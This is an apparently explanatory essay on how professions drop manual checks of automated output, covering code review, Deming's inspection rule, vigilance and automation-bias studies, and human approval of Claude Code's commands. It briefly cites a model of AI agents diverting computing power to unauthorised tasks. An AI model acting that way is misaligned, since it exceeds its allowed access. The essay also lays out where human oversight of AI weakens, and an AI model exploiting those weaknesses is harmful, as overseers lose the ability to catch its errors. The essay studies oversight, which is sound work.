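# How professions stop checking automated output by hand, and what this suggests about human oversight of AI

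## What it means to check a machine's work by hand

In many kinds of work, people expect someone to check a result before anyone relies on it. A bookkeeper adds up a column a second time, and a laboratory scientist reads a test result before it goes to the doctor. Machines now produce a large share of such results. When their output is cheap to produce and mostly right, the people who used to check it often stop, either because they or their employer decide to or because they gradually lose the habit.

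Software development has gone through this change recently. Fiona Fung directs engineering at the AI company Anthropic for Claude Code, a program that writes and changes software on a user's instructions. *Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, 2026) compares her team's old and new ways of working in a table. For the review of new code, the old entry reads "Humans review everything." Under the new one, Claude, the company's AI model, handles style, bugs and tests, and humans review where their expertise is important. Fung still wants a lawyer to judge legal risk, specialists to read security-sensitive code, and product managers and designers to have a say on taste. She expects the division of review between Claude and humans to change again as the models improve.

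A verification norm is a shared expectation in a profession that a person checks certain work before anyone relies on it. The norm requires an output check, which is a check of one particular result, such as recomputing a sum or reading a code change. The alternative is a tool check, in which people test the machine or program that produces the results instead of checking each result. A shopkeeper who adds up one customer's bill again on paper has made an output check on her till. If she rings up a hundred bills whose totals she already knows, and trusts the till from then on, she has made a tool check. Adding up the bill again from the price tags will expose a price she keyed in wrongly, which the test bills could not do because the till was working properly. But the test bills give her reason to trust thousands of later totals that nobody will add up, as long as the later bills resemble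 the ones she tried.

A second machine can also make output checks. When Claude reads a code change and reports faults in it, that individual change has been checked, though not by a person. People then need a tool check to find out how good the machine reviewer is. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced such a reviewer in March 2026, reported that engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. That figure counts false alarms. It doesn't show the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that a check catches, because it leaves out the faults the reviewer missed.

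### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little human input. In *The End of Code Review*, the software researcher Martin Monperrus (2026) describes such an agent as a language model that reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, examines the results, and repeats these steps until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition. Code review is the much older practice of having someone other than the author examine a change to a program before the team adopts it.

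Formal software inspection came from IBM. Michael Fagan had worked in hardware, where an error in silicon meant scrapping the faulty pieces, before he moved to software in 1971. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalled that people in software regarded reworking errors as natural and nobody measured it. He had teams read designs and code systematically, met a good deal of ridicule, and published the method in 1976.

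Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* set out a demanding procedure. Four people took part: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. They studied the material beforehand. In the meeting one of them, usually the coder, paraphrased the design aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the group looked only for errors. The moderator had to make sure the errors were fixed afterwards. Sessions stopped at two hours because the team found errors less effectively after that. Fagan put the pace for operating-system code at about 150 lines an hour.

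Inspections of one business program at the insurer Aetna found 38 errors per thousand statements, or 82% of the 46 per thousand that were ever found. Testing found the rest, and six months of use revealed no more. As is usual with detection rates, the total omits errors that nobody noticed. The result also comes from a single program and was reported by the inventor of the inspection method.

Few teams kept up anything so strict. "Hardly anyone actually did it," writes the programmer Kent Beck in *Party of One for Code Review!*, a post sponsored by a maker of review software. He is relying on memory rather than a count, but Fagan himself reported in 2002 that many organisations did not use inspections, and that many of those that did carried them out poorly.

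Code review then became less formal. Until the late 2000s, most large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to, reviewed changes by email. A contributor sent a change to a mailing list, and the project's members replied with objections. Companies and open-source projects then built tools that showed the changed lines on screen and let reviewers comment beside them. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, announced its pull requests on 23 February 2008. *The pull request* (Cipriani, 2024) describes how the pull request button at first did little more than send someone a message with a link to the author's copy of the code. GitHub added discussion in 2010 and, in *Pull Requests 2.0*, presented the redesigned feature as its "take on code review".

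A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which the author submits for review before it is merged into the main version. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a process in which the author works on a separate copy, then opens the request. Colleagues read the altered lines and comment on them, automated tests run, and the author revises. Someone then merges the change once it has any approvals and test results the project requires.

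Google reviews every change to its main body of code, but the process has become very light compared with the four-person meetings Fagan wanted. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of about nine million reviewed changes. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer.

### What reviewers are there to do

The obvious purpose of checking is to find faults, and programmers name it first. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 78% put finding defects among their top three reasons for reviewing code. But when the researchers sorted 570 review comments by hand, only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors. Twice as many suggested improvements to working code. One developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting but miss security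 problems.

That 14% is a share of comments. Nobody knew how many defects those changes contained, so the detection rate could have been high or low, and the figure does not prove that review fails to find bugs, though people often cite it as proof. The interviews are better evidence that reviewers missed things. Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that their main difficulty was understanding the change, and 91% of those surveyed agreed that unfamiliar files take longer to review.

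The other main purpose of code review is to spread knowledge of the program. All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought this up unprompted. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to force developers to write code that others could understand, and that review also made sure more than one person knew each part. All 44 Google developers who answered a survey about one of their recent changes considered review at Google valuable, though only two reported that the comments had found a bug.

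Whether reviewers learn from code review is harder to establish. Google's records show that developers see clearly more files than they edit, because they also review other people's, and that newcomers receive more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. These records measure exposure and instruction, but not how much developers understand. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier research that found some teaching in 27.41% of pull requests in open-source projects.

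Coding agents make this second purpose harder to achieve, even where they find faults well. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. In a July 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher grants that much of the old delay in asking colleagues about their code was waste, but says that some of it was "the process by which your understanding became mine".

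### The rule and the practice

A verification norm includes both a formal rule and what people do in practice, and either can lapse first. The rule may be a policy, or a setting that blocks a change until someone approves it. The practice can exist without an enforced rule. In the early 2010s, Microsoft's review tool let authors submit changes without approval, but people still reviewed one another's work.

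The reverse is more common in accounts of software teams. Beck admits that he approved changes he had no time to understand, and that he felt both relief and unease when colleagues did the same for him. In March 2026 Anthropic reported complaints from customers that many pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads". At Anthropic, 16% of pull requests received substantive comments before the company introduced its AI reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. A sound change may need no comment, so people did not necessarily ignore the other 84%. Anthropic also sells the reviewer and does not define "substantive". Still, such a large increase suggests that human reviewers had been letting a good deal through. Approval was then "still a human call", in Anthropic's words. Fung published the new norm three months later, so careful human review seems to have declined before the rule changed.

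A team can also begin by changing the rule. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documents a policy file in which a team sets how many people must approve a change to each part of its program, and where Claude may approve. Editing the file changes the rule for everybody at once. But an engineer who likes to read every change can keep doing so for months after that, and the team may rely on that habit without knowing it.

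Outsiders mostly see the rule that a person must review changes. An approval looks the same in the records whether the reviewer spent an hour on the change or a few seconds.

### Five things that can happen to a check

People may drop a check without replacing it. Fagan warned in 1976 that teams under pressure of work tend to postpone inspections or avoid them altogether.

A profession may switch from checking a tool's output to checking the tool itself. Programmers did this with compilers, which translate their code into instructions a processor can run. Specialists test the compiler, and hardly anyone reads the instructions it produces.

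Professions may limit checking by hand to samples or exceptions. Meta's RADAR system automatically reviews a selected set of low- and medium-risk code changes and sends riskier ones to people, according to Brian Houck in DX's *What are code reviews even for*, a newsletter on programmers' productivity.

A check may remain officially required while the people responsible do it superficially. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter *The Pulse* passes on anecdotes about developers who approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments.

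People may also restore the meaning of a sign-off. Before Fagan introduced inspections at IBM, the people responsible for a specification often signed it when the deadline arrived, rarely with a clear understanding of what it contained. He set measurable criteria for calling work finished and had a team examine it, so a signature alone no longer made it complete.

A team can do several of these at once, or move from one to another without ever deciding to. Houck worries about a series of individually reasonable steps that each save a little time. A team might judge one change to be low risk, let a machine do another review, and then see some other approval as hardly necessary.

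Some fields never had a routine of checking. Office workers, for example, wrote spreadsheet formulas for decades without any general expectation that a colleague would read them. Errors in such a field may be common, but they are not evidence that a reliable machine led people to check less.

### Transfer of trust, or neglect

Giving up a hand check can be either neglect or a justified transfer of trust. Monperrus considers it justified in code review. He argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, and that compulsory human review of machine-written code becomes rubber-stamping, which appears to provide assurance but provides little. He would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, novel designs and code for which a named person must be legally accountable. His paper contains no new experiment. Superficial human review is a reason to change the process, but it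 does not by itself show that the replacement catches more problems.

Monperrus is less sure about how knowledge will spread. He argues that agents can write explanations on demand, but concedes that colleagues may talk informally less and that organisations will have to make up for it. Rachel Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, wants them to do so deliberately. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, she proposes that engineers learn from one another by designing and programming together before there is code to review, with human review kept for exceptions. Houck doubts that teams that automate review will find another way to learn what it taught them. These writers disagree partly about what organisations will do once routine human review ends, which no test of an AI reviewer can settle.

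So a team that gives up a hand check has to account for the errors the check used to catch and for whatever else it did. For the errors, the team needs some evidence of how often the machine is wrong in the work it now does, and some way of finding out if that changes. Fung suggests judging whether new processes are taking hold by how quickly newcomers become useful, how long pull requests take, and how many changes involve Claude. None of these measures counts errors, although she does warn against mistaking throughput for success. By October 2026 her colleagues Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang had a more relevant measure. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), they give the aim as the least human review time that does not raise reverts (changes the team has to undo) or incidents. Reverts and incidents reflect only errors that somebody noticed, so counting them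 misses undiscovered faults. It also doesn't measure how much engineers are forgetting about how the program works.

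## When a check costs more than the errors it catches

Every check has a cost, but it saves something only when the output is wrong and the check exposes the error. Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities: the error rate p, which is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them; the detection rate d, which is the share of those errors that a check exposes; the loss L from an error that nobody catches; and the cost c of one check, which is mostly somebody's time.

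An output that nobody checks carries an expected loss of p × L. Checking reduces that to p × (1 − d) × L, since some errors still get past the reviewer, and adds the cost c. So checking pays when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check costs $5, an uncaught error costs $1,000 and reviewers catch 60% of errors. Checking saves money if more than 5 ÷ (0.6 × 1,000), or 0.83%, of outputs are wrong. Below that rate, checking costs more than the errors it catches. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, the break-even rate rises to 1.67%, so a less effective check is harder to justify. The formula leaves out the cost of fixing the errors that reviewers find and the time they lose to false alarms.

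### Deming's rule for factory inspection

Manufacturers face the same choice when parts arrive from a supplier. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave them an all-or-none rule in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that a company divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. It should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and none if it is below. This is the formula above with d set to 1, which assumes that inspection catches every defective part.

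In one of Deming's examples, a television maker bought circuits, 0.015% of which were defective. Testing a circuit cost $0.30 and repairing a television with a bad one cost $30, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were defective, the break-even rate. The company tested every circuit anyway and, with 60 circuits in each television, wasted nearly $18 a set. In a department store, by contrast, inspecting a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, which was twice the break-even rate, so inspecting them all saved money.

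Under the rule, the inspector checks either every part or none, because he knows nothing that distinguishes one part from another. Each inspection has the same cost and the same expected saving, so if one is worthwhile, they all are.

Deming's derivation covers a single kind of part and assumes that replacements are available. It also assumes that the company tests every finished product before shipping it, and that the product fails if the part is bad and passes if it is good. A bad circuit costs the television maker only $30 because this test keeps the faulty set from reaching a customer. There may be no later test to catch a mistake in a legal brief or a computer program, and then L can be far larger and much harder to estimate.

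The process must also be stable. Emmanuel Papadakis, a quality supervisor who applied the rule to several manufacturing cases in 1985, stressed that it applies only if companies monitor the process continuously and make no batches while it is out of control. Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until they no longer needed to inspect every item. In several of Papadakis's cases, companies had still not managed this after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

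Factories use acceptance sampling for intermediate cases. An inspector draws a random sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of defects in the sample. Companies use this method when full inspection would take too long or cost too much, or when the test destroys the item, as firing a bullet does. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a common design that rejects one in 20 batches at the quality level the buyer finds acceptable and accepts one in 10 at the level the buyer wants to keep out.

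Sampling a batch is useful only if quality varies between batches. If every item had the same known chance of being defective, independently of the others, inspectors would learn nothing about the rest of the batch from a sample. An AI model that does one familiar task is close to Deming's stable process. Updating the model or giving it a different kind of work in effect starts a new batch.

### Safer outputs, larger losses

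Suppose a company that uses the $5 check produces 100 outputs a month, of which 2% are wrong. That rate is above break-even, so its staff check every output. On average, they catch 1.2 of the two expected errors and miss 0.8. The company then adopts a better machine, which lowers the error rate to 0.5% and makes outputs so cheap that the company produces 2,000 a month. At the new error rate, a check costs more than it saves on average.

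| | Before | After, no checks | After, full checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors that escape | 0.8 | 10 | 4 |
| Loss from escaped errors | $800 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of checks | $500 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Total cost per output | $13 | $5 | $7 |

An unchecked output is now wrong 0.5% of the time, less often than a checked one used to be (0.8%). Yet the loss from errors rises from $800 to $10,000. Even so, full checking would raise the company's total costs by $4,000. The company is better off than before if each additional output is worth more than $5, but whoever suffers the errors has more than twelve times as many to deal with.

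Real reviewers can also vary how long they look. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher models checking as a search in which a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error in a faulty draft. An error that escapes takes up ten hours of someone's time, while one that the reviewer catches takes ten minutes to fix. The reviewer stops looking when another minute is no longer worth it. That takes about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong and about four if 2% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. A more accurate machine therefore shortens the checking but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out wrong until its own error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer stops checking altogether. That share stays exactly constant because of how Lijo assumes the chance of finding an error grows with time.

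Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, giving it explicit costs and drafts based on company filings. As the stated error rate rose, the reviewer switched from no checking to full checking near the break-even point instead of increasing its checking gradually. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, up from none. The experiment involved no people, so it shows only how a reviewer that follows costs can respond to a false belief about p.

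### When there are too few reviewers

So far we have assumed that the company could check everything. But if its people have time to check only H of N outputs, coverage can't exceed H/N, even if the formula gives a higher figure. If they can check 100 a month and output rises from 100 to 2,000, coverage falls from 100% to 5%. At the same 2% error rate, every output is still worth checking, but 1,900 go unchecked and about 39 errors escape. To bring the number of escaped errors back to the original 0.8, the machine's error rate would have to fall to about 0.04%, a fiftieth of what it was.

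The reviewers could instead glance at all 2,000 outputs, but d would fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence of this from patent offices. After promotions left examiners less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were weaker.

Hiring more reviewers only postpones overload if the work keeps growing at a compound rate. Naito calculates that when the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. Naito has not calibrated the model to any institution, and it covers only fields such as patents and scientific publishing, where outsiders can submit as much as they like and no mechanical test can settle whether a submission is right. It does not cover a hospital that uses AI to help a fixed staff with diagnoses,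 because the number of patients limits the number of outputs. Software teams are somewhere in between, because coding agents have greatly increased the number of changes to review, but a team can decide how many it asks for.

### Verification as the scarce input

Some economists have extended this bottleneck to the whole economy. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the limit on growth is people's capacity to verify what AI agents do. Agents take over a task once automating it costs less than a human wage. People verify the result only if doing so costs less than a budget, B, which is the most the user of the agent will pay for safety on that task. The cost of verifying is

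wage × feedback time ÷ experience.

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether something was right. It may be milliseconds for an error that a compiler reports, or years for a venture capital investment. Experienced people can judge sooner, but they may also charge more.

Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues expect companies to automate them anyway. They measure the resulting harm by multiplying the amount of work AI agents do by the share nobody verifies and by the share that departs from what people intended. If agents do 1,000 units of work, with 60% unverified and 10% departing from what people intended, the harm is 60 units. If the work grows tenfold and the unverified share rises to 80%, while the 10% stays the same, the harm is 800 units. Catalini and colleagues expect the unverified share to rise because automation removes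 the routine work through which people gain the experience to verify.

In the core model, B does not depend on the error rate, so checks disappear because they become too expensive, even if errors are as common as ever, whereas under Deming's break-even rule they disappear because errors become rare. Catalini and colleagues connect the two only in a sketched extension, where a company's best budget rises with its legal liability and the volume of work, and falls as its agents become better aligned with what people want.

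The model includes no estimates of the size of these effects, and it takes wages and budgets as given. Its conclusion that verification stays scarce also follows partly from its definitions. Once a check becomes measurable, as an automated test is, it counts as execution in the model, so "verification" covers only what machines can't yet do.

Some automated checks have become very cheap. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes automated tests for planning problems that a language model has put into mathematical form. The tests take 0.014 seconds per problem and cost roughly a thousandth as much as generating the formulation. If a test costs a tenth of a cent and catches only 20% of errors that would each cost $1,000, it saves money whenever more than one output in 200,000 is wrong. So as errors become rarer, a weak automated check can remain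 worthwhile long after a careful human check costs more than it saves, though the automated check in this example would still miss 80% of errors.

Catalini and colleagues accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to verify. They object to using AI to judge other AI where no easy check exists, because the two may share blind spots. They argue that measured verification then rises while actual reliability falls. This is plausible, but they assume a large penalty for shared errors rather than measuring it.

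Between these extremes, whether a tool is worth using under full review depends on the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, concludes that such a tool pays for itself when checking takes much less work than producing the output, as in copying fields out of documents, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) compares verifying an AI's answer with trusting it and with ignoring it. By its formulas, if a right answer is worth $20 and a wrong one costs $1,000, a $5 check that catches every error is the best choice when between 0.5% and 75% of answers are wrong. If the check costs more than about $19.60, it is not the best choice at any error rate.

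More verification does not necessarily make everyone better off. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models companies whose AI agents divert computing power to unauthorised tasks. If all companies spend more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. But welfare can improve if companies together shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification. This is compatible with Catalini and colleagues' view that companies left to themselves verify too little, since both results depend on harm that no single company pays for.

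### Losses that fall on someone else

The break-even rule counts the whole loss from an error, but the person who decides whether to check may bear little of it. If an employee bears the full $5 cost of the time spent checking but only a tenth of the $1,000 loss, her break-even error rate rises from 0.83% to 8.3%. At an error rate of 2%, she will skip a $5 check that would save $12 on average, mostly for other people.

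Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rare. The example above shows why. If an employer charges reviewers for each error they let through, the charge must exceed $417 to make a $5 check worthwhile for them when 2% of outputs are wrong, and $1,667 when 0.5% are wrong. A $1,000 error does less damage than that second charge, so the employer should drop the check. But if the error would cost $100,000, the check is still well worth making, and the employer needs four times the incentive that was enough at 2%.

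### Losses too rare to appear in the records

An average recorded loss of $1,000 per error may leave out rare errors that cost far more. Suppose that of every 1,000 errors, 999 cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 million. The true average is then almost $2,000, and the break-even error rate is 0.42%, so a company with an error rate of 0.5% ought to check. But with 2,000 outputs a month it makes ten errors a month, and can expect a million-dollar error only about once in eight years. Until one occurs, its records will show an average loss of $1,000, and checking will appear to cost more than it saves.

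The error rate is also hard to establish. Lijo points out that a team needs about 350 error-free audits in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below his 0.85% threshold. This assumes the auditors miss nothing. If they catch only 60% of errors, the team needs about 600 for the 0.83% threshold in the company example. If the loss from an error is ten times larger, the threshold falls to a tenth of its value and the team needs ten times as many audits.

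### Knowing when to start again

Even a well-founded decision to stop checking can go out of date, and people may not notice because the checks were also how they learned the error rate. Naito notes that institutions see only the errors they detect. When checking stops, the number of detected errors falls to nearly zero, just as it would if the machine had stopped making errors. Complaints may eventually reveal a problem, but only after it has caused a loss.

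A small random sample largely solves this. Suppose the company stops routine checks but still has someone check 100 of its 2,000 monthly outputs, chosen at random. This costs $500 and, at an error rate of 0.5%, prevents about $300 of losses. The sample falls $200 short of breaking even, but that $200 pays for information about whether the break-even rule still justifies skipping routine checks.

The company could resume full checking whenever the sample contains two or more errors. At the usual 0.5% error rate, that would happen by chance in about 4% of months. If the rate jumped to 5%, which would cost the company $90,000 more a month, full checking would resume within the first month 81% of the time. If it rose to 2%, the chance would be 34% in any one month and 71% over three. The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who picks the outputs that look suspicious may catch more errors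 but won't learn how common they are overall. A random sample would also almost certainly miss the one-in-a-thousand error that costs $1 million.

Deming attached the same condition to his rule, saying that a company that stops inspecting should still check enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. The US military's sampling standard MIL-STD-105D set rules for both reducing inspection and restoring it. As Brown and Rutemiller describe it, inspectors could move to smaller samples after accepting ten batches in a row if the total number of defects stayed within a limit. They had to return to normal inspection if a later sample contained too many defects. Critics found the switching rules difficult to learn and administer, and too severe for suppliers whose quality was close to the acceptable level.

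## Why people miss the errors of a reliable machine

In experiments, people usually catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, but the break-even formula uses a fixed detection rate d. With d fixed, if a machine's error rate falls to a quarter of what it was, each check prevents a quarter of the losses it used to. Suppose instead that the company's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and its reviewers' detection rate falls with it, from 60% to 30%. A $5 check that used to save $12 on average now saves $1.50.

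### Watching for too long

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for German submarines by radar missed more of them the longer they watched, even though they were thoroughly trained and clearly wanted to do well. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, military personnel watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second and occasionally jumped two. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the pointer made 12 of these double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one in a hundred movements.

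Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Other laboratories found the same pattern at different levels of accuracy. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three of these curves. In them, people detected 67% to 85% of signals at the start and about 50% to 75% at the end.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message urging the watcher to try harder did the same, but only for a while. Warning watchers beforehand that signals would be more frequent at a certain time had no effect. Noyes adds, in a short history of the subject, that shorter spells of work and feedback on results also helped.

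A watcher can miss a double jump because she has become worse at telling it from a single one, because she now wants stronger evidence before she reports anything, or because she is not looking. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such decisions, uses false alarms to separate these explanations. Someone who wants stronger evidence reports fewer real signals and raises fewer false alarms. The National Research Council chapter attributes much of the decline to this stricter standard. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent experiments support both a stricter standard and lapses of attention, with weaker evidence that people lose the ability to see the difference. The two supported explanations are hard to tell apart, because a person who has stopped looking reports no real signals and raises no false alarms.

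### Leaving the machine to itself

Automation complacency means that people monitor a machine less once they have come to expect it to work. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance. Their 24 volunteers used a simplified flight simulator, where they steered, managed fuel and monitored an automatic system that was supposed to deal with engine faults. The system handled 87.5% of faults at its better setting and 56.25% at its worse one. For some volunteers the setting stayed the same throughout, while for others it switched every ten minutes.

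Volunteers with a system whose reliability varied caught 82% of the faults it missed, while those with a constantly reliable system caught 33%, although average reliability was the same across the two groups. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Other volunteers, who had nothing to do except monitor the system, detected faults very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied.

So the faults were easy to see, and people missed them because they were attending to something else. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later studies and concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. Most people who check a machine's work also have their own work competing for their attention.

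### Errors too rare to expect

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in artificial X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that psychologists have since found that radiologists, American airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

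People miss still rarer items even more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. The two groups contained different objects, so some of the gap may come from how hard each object was to recognise.

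People sometimes miss a target because they answer before they have finished looking. Chen and Howe (2016) explain in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that in easy searches people get used to pressing "absent", and catch many of their own mistakes if they can correct their last answer. In harder searches, neither letting people correct their answer nor making them search for longer helps.

Wolfe's group also gave people other targets to look for. Putting a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help people detect a gun that appeared in 1% of them, but including common tools did help them find a rare tool. If the same holds for written work, correcting many spelling mistakes may not make a reviewer any more likely to notice a false figure.

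*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tested worked. People searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which held a target. Between these bags, they were given ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which held a target, with feedback during the bursts. They then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe tested a continuous version on volunteers who searched for a faint letter T. They gave one searcher extra images with known targets, which raised the share containing a T from 4% to 44%. This searcher found more targets than two searchers who saw only the ordinary images, but also raised more false alarms. A second experiment with tumour-like blobs had the same result, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

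*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the problem is daydreaming. The experiment analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between the groups. However, the researchers relied on self-reports and did not control when minds wandered. They also still think that rarity has some direct effect.

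### Following wrong advice

Automation bias means following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the standard experiment, in which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 students at a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The students knew that the instruments were always right.

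Students with the aid responded to 59% of events when it failed to prompt them, while students with only the instruments responded to 97%. Psychologists call a missed response of this kind an omission error. A commission error is doing what the machine wrongly recommends, and students did this about 65% of the time when the aid contradicted the instruments. The aid did help when it worked. *Automation*, a NASA report on this research, gives an accuracy of 88.67% with the aid and 83.68% without it, excluding the events on which the aid erred. Whether people do better overall with such an aid therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

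Doctors respond to language models in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a model's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given unaltered recommendations. The trial was small and used no real patients. It also had no group working without a model, so it can't show whether physicians do worse with bad advice than with none.

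People also object less often when objecting takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-generated suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it, but the researchers did not assign those attitudes, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

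Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. A person may fail to look at the evidence that would expose an error, or may look at it without taking it in. Requiring someone to open the relevant screen or file can prevent only the first failure.

### Whether a second checker helps

If one reviewer catches 60% of errors, two who work independently should catch 84%, because the second would find 60% of what the first missed. Experiments have often shown much less benefit. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to overlook events that the automation had failed to report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

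One explanation is that the same errors are hard for everyone to catch. Chen and Howe note that in the luggage experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, and that a pair did no better than its better member.

People may also put in less effort when they share responsibility. At the company's original 2% error rate, a lone reviewer's $5 check saves $12 on average. If a colleague independently catches 60% of the same errors, only the other 40% depend on her, so her check saves $4.80, which is less than it costs. Even a reviewer who pays for every error herself would save money by skipping it. Her colleague can reason the same way. If both become less careful, until each catches only 37% of errors, together they catch about 60%, the same share that one careful reviewer would catch alone.

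The crew experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If crews miss errors because they share the effort, making one person answerable should help, but the evidence for that is mixed. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that telling some of them they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming instrument readings that had not been there, so asking reviewers whether they checked is a poor way to find out.

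### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment, published in August, on how well people handle these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

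The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, a program that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed six that testers had stopped. Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

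People would also have added little as a second check. Both people and the classifier stopped the same 137 commands, and both missed the same 110. If either could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. People caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall rate of 13.6%, so the commands that the classifier missed tended to be harder for people to catch too.

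The decline during the session looks like the one Mackworth found, but this experiment is weaker evidence of a decline than his. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures of 17% and 5% come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start.

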